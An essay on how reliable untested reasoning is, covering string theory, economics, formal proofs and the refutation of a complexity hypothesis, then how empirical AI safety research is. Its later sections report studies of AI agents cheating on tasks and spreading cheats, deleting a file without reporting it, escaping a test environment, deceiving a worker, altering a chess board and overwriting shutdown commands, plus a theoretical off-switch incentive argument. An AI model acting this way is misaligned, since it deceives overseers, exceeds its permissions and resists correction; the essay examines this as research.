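That disappointment is evidence for the error premise, but string theory itself isn't, because no experiment has shown whether it is right or wrong. String theory also met von Neumann's condition about neighbouring subjects in an unexpected way. In 1991 physicists used ideas from it to count certain curves on a six-dimensional space and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found a mistake in their computer program, and the physicists' number was correct. This confirmed that the string theorists' methods worked as mathematics, but it was not evidence that the theory describes the physical world.

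The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, defended the theorists in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that three kinds of evidence can earn a theory some trust before anyone tests it directly. Physicists may have looked hard for an alternative and found none. The theory may explain things it was never designed to explain. And earlier theories in the same research tradition may have had similar support and later passed their tests. For example, physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and long before experiments detected it, most of them expected to find it.

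A failed search for alternatives is stronger evidence that none exist when the search was more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good rival to string theory exists. If physicists had an 80% chance of finding any such rival, their failure lowers the chance that it exists to about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, it falls to about 47%. Smolin's complaint about hiring therefore matters to Dawid's argument, because a field that employs few people to develop rivals learns little from not finding any. Dawid's appeal to earlier successful theories has a similar weakness, since experimenters were correcting particle physicists throughout the decades when those theories took shape.

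### Economics

Economists had less excuse than string theorists for working without evidence, since wages and factories are easier to observe than strings. In his 1970 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Wassily Leontief complained that his colleagues built elaborate models on assumptions they hadn't checked. Leontief, who later won a Nobel prize for his tables of how industries supply each other, made an exception for agricultural economists, who worked closely with experts on crops and soil. In a 1982 letter to *Science*, he reported that just over half of the articles in a leading economics journal over the previous five years were mathematical models without any data.

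Trade theorists reasoned that a country with plenty of capital would export goods that take a lot of capital to make. The United States had more capital per worker than any of its rivals, but in 1953 the economist Wassily Leontief calculated that its exports needed less capital per worker than the American goods that competed with imports. Economists spent decades trying to explain the result, for example by counting workers' skills as a form of capital. They kept much of the theory but stopped treating its simplest version as obvious.

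In 2015 Paul Romer described a subtler problem, which he called "mathiness". An economist writes a model in symbols and then describes it in words that claim more than the symbols support. One of his examples was a growth model with an ingredient called "location", which he thought had no clear meaning. A reader can check the algebra in such a paper and find no errors, because the mistake is in how the words describe the algebra.

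By then most economists had turned to data. Daniel Hamermesh classified articles in three leading journals and found that the share that was purely theoretical fell from more than half in 1983 to about a fifth in 2011. One of the studies that encouraged the change tested the textbook prediction that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and found no sign that it had cut jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records and got a result less favourable to the minimum wage. Economists became less sure of the textbook prediction, and they still disagree about how large the effect is.

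### Proof as a check

Reasoning can also contain mistakes that economic data would never reveal. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, software from Axiom Math found that a famous 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann rested on an assumption he had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers of Harvard had taught the theorem dozens of times. When he told colleagues about the gap, they assumed Aumann knew about it.

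Mathematicians hold their proofs to a stricter standard than economists do, but they also take a good deal on trust. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that mathematics has escaped the replication crisis of other sciences but has few qualified referees willing to check long, specialized proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some of the most celebrated proofs in his field and relied on their authors and on other people who he hoped had read them.

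A project by Axiom Math showed how well this mixture of checking and trust had worked in one very large case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these simple groups, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker (2026), in *Big mathematics*, treat the classification as possibly the first case of mathematics on an industrial scale, and are studying how much it depended on trust and consensus.

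The trust was sometimes premature. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the proof of one large case was still an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026 Axiom released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the argument in Lean, a proof assistant, in 24 days. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, a proof assistant verifies every logical step, including the many that people leave out because they seem obvious. Most of the problems found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 departures from the published record that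 were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. This false step had stood for 40 years in one of the most important proofs of the century, but the theorem was true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how they proved it another way. This is about as good a record as anyone could expect from 15,000 pages of reasoning with no experiments, and the mathematicians were working to a standard of proof that hardly any other subject can meet.

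Even a proof that a computer has checked needs some interpretation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends some tests before anyone relies on AI-written code. An obvious question is whether the statement in the code means what mathematicians think it means, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. Xena also reports that, of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, three had to be retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

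### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of OpenAI's results that month overturned a belief computer scientists had held since 1999 about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The question is whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied.

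With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. People had found faster methods that took roughly 1.3ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.4*n*), but the number of steps still doubled with every few switches added. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles.

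Nobody could prove the hypothesis, but many researchers built on it. For instance, if it held, the obvious way to find *k* people in a network who all know each other was close to the best possible. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted an explanation of why people believed this and similar conjectures, and published it afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and found none. This is Dawid's argument from a failed search, applied to algorithms instead of theories.

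OpenAI's model found a faster method. Ignoring constants, its exponent is *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so no constant *c* can work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists a second proof from Anthropic and simpler ones that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted within days. Fortnow also points out that the results built on the hypothesis have lost their support but haven't become false, and some may turn out to be true for other reasons.

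No experiment could have revealed the mistake. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method just tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so a test on real computers, however long, would have shown no improvement over trying every setting.

Gasarch had discussed three such conjectures in his draft, and AI systems refuted all three within about a month. A fourth that he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. The margins were sometimes tiny. Researchers had believed that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and Anthropic's method takes about *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers that saves roughly 1%, again ignoring constants. The experts were wrong about the exact exponent, but anyone who had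 used *n*² as an estimate would have been only slightly off.

They had also been fairly careful about what they claimed. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Researchers who used the hypothesis normally stated it as a condition in their theorems, so when it proved false they knew which results to re-examine.

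Impagliazzo and Paturi did not resist the correction, and joined the group trying to understand the refutation of their own hypothesis, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report from *China Science Daily*. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group rewrote it before publication. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise describes such manuscripts as a kind of raw research data. The logic was sound, but people in the field still had to do a lot of work to learn from it.

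### Kuhn's case for insulation

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that isolation from the rest of society is one reason sciences advance. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described most research as puzzle-solving. Scientists who share a theory and a set of methods can pick problems they have good reason to think they can solve. They write for colleagues who share their assumptions, so they needn't defend the foundations of the subject in every paper. Kuhn expected them to solve problems faster than doctors and engineers, who often have to tackle a problem because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools for it.

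If he was right, preferring tractable puzzles is not a fault. But the scientists he described, though shielded from the public, still had to check their theories against observations. Because they expected exact results, they noticed small discrepancies that an outsider would have ignored. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by a little over a hundredth of a degree per century on modern figures. He had earlier explained a similar irregularity in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. So he predicted another planet, later named Vulcan, close to the Sun. Several people thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

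Newton's followers kept believing his theory for more than half a century after the anomaly appeared, which Kuhn would have considered normal. This did little harm because astronomers kept measuring the orbit, and the discrepancy never went away. A community equally loyal to its theory but unable to make such measurements would have had no reason to doubt it.

AI safety doesn't fit neatly into Kuhn's account. Most people in the field say they chose their problem because it is urgent, as Kuhn says doctors do. If the critics are right that they chose it for the puzzles, Kuhn's account suggests they should make steady progress, but perhaps on questions that matter less than the one they set out to answer.

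### Calculating before the test

The Los Alamos physicists in Cegłowski's opening story had to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because the only direct test was to explode one. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test, so the wartime version may have differed in detail.

The physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast hot electrons would radiate energy away. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they collided.

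Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. At the worst temperature, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, an uncomfortably small margin. But reaching that temperature would have meant heating a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. That would have taken the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of material, and the bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

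Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were beforehand. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that they already knew ignition was impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts before that test. The 1946 paper ended by recommending further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later calculations supported its conclusion. The world's survival is weaker evidence than one might think, since nobody would have been left to record the other outcome.

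Eight years later, the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute little to the explosion. The known physics was sound and the physicists were as able as before, but they had overlooked a reaction that made lithium-7 contribute a great deal.

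Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in 2010 why such oversights matter so much when someone calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The argument behind the calculation may itself be flawed, so the full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and in those cases the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the calculated figure. A physicist can reduce this added risk by having other people look for flaws, but not by calculating the original figure more precisely.

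### What the better cases had in common

We can't use these examples to estimate how often untested reasoning fails, because people chose them to make a point. A critic of AI safety will mention string theory or the ape language experiments of the 1970s, and a defender will mention the Higgs boson or the atmospheric calculation. Either could cite Le Verrier, who predicted both Neptune and the nonexistent planet Vulcan. Textbooks are also far more likely to preserve successful predictions than failed ones, and we can't count a field as a success or a failure if its claims are never tested.

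A fair sample would start with a list of untested claims that experts in many fields accepted in, say, 1960, drawn up by someone who didn't know how they had turned out. Gasarch's conjectures are slightly better than most examples in this respect, because he wrote down his reasons before the answers were known. But he picked his favourites, and four conjectures from one field are far too few to estimate a rate.

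In these examples, how abstract a field was made surprisingly little difference to whether its conclusions held up. Group theory is much further from observation than the economics of the minimum wage, yet its main conclusion held up better than the textbook account of wages. Group theorists can check each other's proofs, while string theorists and their critics have no comparable way to settle whether string theory describes the world.

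The reliability of conclusions about the physical world depended heavily on whether someone had tested the premises. The atmospheric calculation rested on well-understood forces, and the physicists assumed the worst where they lacked measurements. The designers of Castle Bravo filled a gap in their knowledge with a convenient assumption, and Leontief accused his fellow economists of routinely doing the same.

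It also helped when people stated their assumptions explicitly. Computer scientists could tell which results would fail if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false, because they stated it as a condition in their theorems. By contrast, many string theorists had lost track of what Mandelstam had proved, and Romer worried about readers who could not distinguish a model from its author's opinions.

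## How much AI safety research is tested against real systems

Early AI safety research was tested by experiment about as little as string theory. Many AI safety researchers now test AI systems every day, so the premise that the field is among those that give little feedback may be out of date.

### Theory first at MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization now called MIRI in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work. In the 2010s MIRI's researchers worked mainly on what they called agent foundations, mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One question was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues answered it with an algorithm far too slow for practical use. Other mathematicians could check the proofs,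 but experiments had no bearing on them.

MIRI also studied how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task and none if it is switched off first, and it expects someone to press the switch. If disabling the switch loses it only one point, it will score higher by doing so. Its designers could offer 11 points for stopping early, but then it would press the switch itself. If they offer exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but no reason to keep the switch working either. Nate Soares and colleagues worked through such problems in 2015 without finding a full solution. Their reasoning holds for a machine that maximizes a score, but it can't show whether anyone will build one.

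The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda summarizes the case for starting with concepts in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an old and unfinished guide to the field. The argument is that people who are confused about what intelligence and values are can't rely on any of their other work, because they don't know what it should achieve. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2018 dialogue about people who want to reach the Moon but don't know calculus or the laws of motion. They can test bigger and bigger rockets without learning where to point them. He thought they should first work out how to fire a cannonball that would circle an airless Earth forever. The comparison supports MIRI's approach less than it seems to, because Newton could check his theory against the Moon's actual orbit, and MIRI's researchers had nothing similar.

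In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that involved more programming, and kept most of the results private. It announced in 2020 that this work had largely failed and that its leaders were no longer hopeful enough to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it said that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to succeed in time, and prioritized persuading governments and the public that development of the most advanced systems had to stop.

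MIRI ran few experiments, but it did give up a method it had worked on for years. Its leaders nevertheless became more worried about AI. Critics may conclude that no result could weaken their belief that AI is dangerous. MIRI's defenders can correctly answer that failing to solve a problem is some evidence that the problem is hard. But the failure is not evidence that the machines MIRI worries about will exist. Outsiders can't judge how informative the failure was, because MIRI published so little of the work.

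### The laboratories' case for experiment

AI companies have argued for trying safety methods on real systems before the theory is complete. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) held that nobody can plan safety methods for large models in advance, so researchers have to try them, see how they fail and revise them. It added that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) described safety as a science in which researchers learn from releasing systems in stages as well as from theory. OpenAI had once expected highly capable AI to arrive at a single moment, but now expected a series of steps, each helping people prepare for the next.

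This argument suits both companies, because it makes building and selling powerful models part of making them safe. It is still partly right, since nobody can study how a large language model misbehaves without having one. That doesn't settle whether lessons from present models apply to much stronger ones.

Turning to experiments also made researchers more dependent on AI companies. According to Transformer, a university could afford to train a language model less than ten years ago, when a handful of processors was enough. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication and commented mostly on how the findings would look. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the company demanded much less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about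 its downsides. If these accounts are typical, the published experiments may make AI look safer than it is, the opposite of the bias critics of AI safety usually allege.

### Counting the research

Funding and training figures show that the field has grown, but they don't separate experimental work from theoretical work. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

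In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted papers by type. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on November 1, 2023, and followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 candidates. They discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to a narrow use, which left 383.

| Main type of work | Papers | Share |
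|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, with tests | 115 | 30.0% |
| Simulated agents | 86 | 22.5% |
| Benchmarks, datasets and other tools for analysis | 48 | 12.5% |
| Algorithms, with proofs | 34 | 8.9% |
| Theoretical frameworks | 24 | 6.3% |
| Design frameworks | 21 | 5.5% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 21 | 5.5% |
| Philosophy | 15 | 3.9% |
| Literature reviews | 12 | 3.1% |
| Real-world testing | 7 | 1.8% |

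More than half of the papers tested algorithms or trained agents in simulations. Only 73, or 19%, were philosophical or gave theoretical algorithms or frameworks. In a separate comparison, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted 127 entries with a sufficient evaluation and 64 with only theoretical results. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) says that about two-thirds of papers "propose or empirically test" concrete remedies, a description that also covers untested remedies.

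Most of these papers are not about the dangers that Cegłowski mocked, so the figures do not refute the membership premise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also labelled the risks that each paper addressed. The most common label, used 110 times, was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as a classifier that fails on blurred photographs. They used "undesirable behaviour" only 20 times, for a group that includes the work on machines that resist correction or rewrite their own goals, and the few papers directly about existential risk. The work they describe in this group is mostly mathematical proofs and theoretical arguments. The small part of AI safety that critics have in mind was therefore still largely theoretical in the peer-reviewed literature up to 2023, although the field as a whole was largely experimental.

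The review also leaves out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many people who worry about AI catastrophe publish first. Including those forums would probably raise the share of theory. But the review stops at November 2023, and adding later work would probably raise the share of experiments, because researchers could by then test language models that held conversations and wrote programs. AE Studio's 2024 survey also suggests a higher share of experiments, since respondents showed little enthusiasm for theory.

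The definition of the field makes an even bigger difference. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 English-language articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, which it puts at 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly 150 times as many as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. A percentage of "AI safety research" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these literatures it refers to. A more direct way to test the premise is to look at what happened when researchers tested particular theoretical predictions in experiments.

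### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Nanda's guide describes an old worry about training. Developers select a network because it behaves well on the training data, but many different networks would do that, and they may behave quite differently in other situations. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had children, but it produced people who wanted things like food, status and pleasure, which usually led to children until contraception was invented.

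In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security holes, without warning the user, and then asked them about unrelated subjects. Unexpectedly, some of the answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Those models showed little of the effect, so the code alone couldn't explain it.

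The experiment could easily have come out differently. If the models had written insecure code but otherwise behaved normally, that would have suggested that narrow training has only narrow effects. The older theory only partly predicted the result. According to that theory, behaviour outside the training data might be unpredictable, but it did not predict that training on insecure code would make a model hostile.

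Other researchers have since produced the effect in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times per prompt. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model trained on medical advice, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model.

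Such percentages are less exact than they look. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. Another language model usually grades the answers. When Gupta and colleagues graded one set of answers with different judges and cut-off scores, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and design, and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With training on crude but harmless text about excrement, the share was 4.52%.

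Researchers may therefore be partly measuring the damage that any odd training does to a model's safety training. That damage seems unlikely to account for rates near 30%, but those rates came from different models, prompts and judges, and the choice of judge alone had changed one result more than threefold. This is an ordinary scientific dispute that a fairly cheap experiment could settle, by running the harmful and harmless training side by side to find out how much of the effect is specific to harmful material.

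### Cheating on tasks

Another old prediction is that people who train AI systems on a measurable stand-in for what they want will get the stand-in instead. Nanda's guide credits the version called "you get what you measure" to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system trained to win a video game may learn to collect points without ever finishing the game, and researchers call this small-scale version reward hacking. A powerful system told to raise national income might do so at the expense of everything that income was supposed to buy.

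Testing against real systems is now common enough in AI safety research that there are public rankings of models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheated on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

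OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If none of these models had cheated, the prediction would have looked badly wrong, at least for present systems. The results support it, but they count against the stronger claim that cheating must increase as systems become more capable. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable systems, had the seven lowest cheating rates. Two Google models differed by more than 50 percentage points, which also suggests that the problem depends a good deal on how developers train a model. However, the tasks are simulated, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that nobody can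 train a model on them, which means outsiders can't check whether they are fair.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found AI models cheating in its own tests of their cybersecurity skills, though nobody had prompted them to. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute used an automated monitor to review what each model did, and checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified. It treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time.

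How often a model cheats and how much damage it does matter more than the fact that every model cheated. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was a small-scale example of something theorists had long imagined, machines doing harm in pursuit of a score.

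### Cheating that spreads between agents

Theorists have also worried that AI systems that behave well alone may behave badly together. Nanda's guide notes that people mostly thought of alignment as getting one system to cooperate with its operator, though there might be many of both in the future. Such interactions were hard to study for years because few people had large groups of capable agents to observe.

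*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code aimed at particular inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually with code that returned the wrong answer on that test.

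Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs. What they saw there made a great difference:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

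The figures come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The idea that cheating spreads would have failed if agents had cheated equally often whatever they saw, and it did fail in some of the experiments. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 4.1% for the same model, so it does sometimes cheat on other tasks. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of developers may depend on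 the test.

Vaid writes in the summary that cheating emerged spontaneously in teams, because 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. But the team instructions included a sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a further experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and only 4 of 68 agents cheated when Vaid removed it from the team instructions. The agents may have taken the sentence as a hint about what their employer really wanted. They still broke an explicit rule, but "spontaneous" overstates the finding, because they were responding to one line of the instructions.

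Agents might also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass, not because they take it as permission. Vaid predicted that the "accepted" label would drive copying, and it had a large effect, but most agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Both explanations are probably partly true. Vaid could compare the two explanations because the experiments changed one feature at a time, which earlier research on misbehaving AI often didn't do.

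### Apes, horses and language models

Experiments don't guarantee that researchers will correct their mistakes. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists who tried to teach language to apes collected a huge number of observations and still misled themselves for years. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this ape research with research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't share. Summerfield and colleagues worked at the AI Security Institute, and they say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

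Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer and taught her 132 signs. Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs and declared in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans. The researchers were attached to their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs, and seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

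Herbert Terrace of Columbia University at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language, and he hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded the sessions and counted what Nim did, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, much as the owner of a horse called Clever Hans had unknowingly shown it when to stop tapping out the answer to a sum. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that began "give orange me give eat orange" and continued in the same way. Nim seemed to be repeating signs until he got the fruit rather than using grammar. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for ape-language research collapsed.

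Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. For example, journalists and researchers often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lacked a suitable comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities from evaluators, but a model that was just following instructions would do the same. In another, models played chess against a strong program and sometimes altered the board. One model, o3, tried this in 74% of games, which is hard to explain away. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves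 as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, although it might just have been playing badly.

Summerfield and colleagues think weak theory makes such results hard to interpret. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. A test with the same structure could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then inform it that another is better, but wavering between desserts would not seem dangerous. The terms researchers use add to the problem. One study found that models could usually tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and called this "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs knows whether its own computer is indoors.

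Their last concern is that the researchers expected to find scheming. Most studies came from a small group of people who already thought dangerous AI was near, and none of the main ones had passed peer review at the time. We would expect this risk from the critics' premise about error, except that the ape researchers had plenty of observations. They collected them in a way that was unlikely to prove their beliefs wrong, which shows that an empirical field can also be insulated from evidence.

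The comparison has limits, some of which Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. AI models improve every few months, which gives researchers a reason to hurry that those studying chimpanzees didn't have. Summerfield and colleagues also praise AI researchers for releasing data and code, which lets outsiders repeat an experiment in an afternoon, whereas experiments with Nim depended on a single chimpanzee. They commend the emergent misalignment study, among others, for testing when the effect appeared and preregistering some of its analysis.

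### Replies and corrections

Some researchers would reply that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous. Gupta and colleagues cite the argument by Stephen Casper and others that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation long after the harm was apparent. If missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, weak evidence can justify action. Summerfield and colleagues worry that people who let the stakes affect how they read the evidence will end up sharing a view that doesn't match the facts. These positions are compatible, since a town can evacuate because of a 10% chance of a flood and still report the chance as 10%.

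Gupta and colleagues try to separate the claims a study can support. Showing that a model gives false answers at a certain rate may justify monitoring it. Showing that those answers mislead people strengthens the case for restricting its use. Claiming that the model intends to deceive requires evidence about causes, which researchers can gather, for example, by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

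They also tested other researchers' tools for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. These often gave false alarms when the model was being sarcastic, translating someone else's lie or playing a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs. DeceptionBench is a set of tests whose grading reportedly matched human judgement 97.1% of the time, but 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to tell whether an answer was true. Such errors were published, but other researchers found them within about a year.

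Research on shutdown shows how an early interpretation can be corrected. In one experiment, models worked through maths problems until they received a message that their computer was about to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after being told to allow the shutdown, and many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and to the models' training to finish tasks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the results can't yet distinguish self-preservation from these explanations.

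That conclusion only partly counts against the theory MIRI developed in 2015. The machine in that argument disabled its off switch because stopping would lower its score, not because it feared death. A model that resists shutdown to finish its math problems therefore fits the argument fairly well, but one that resists only because it can't tell which instruction matters more does not. The experiment forced people to separate these two explanations, which they hadn't needed to do when the argument was purely theoretical.

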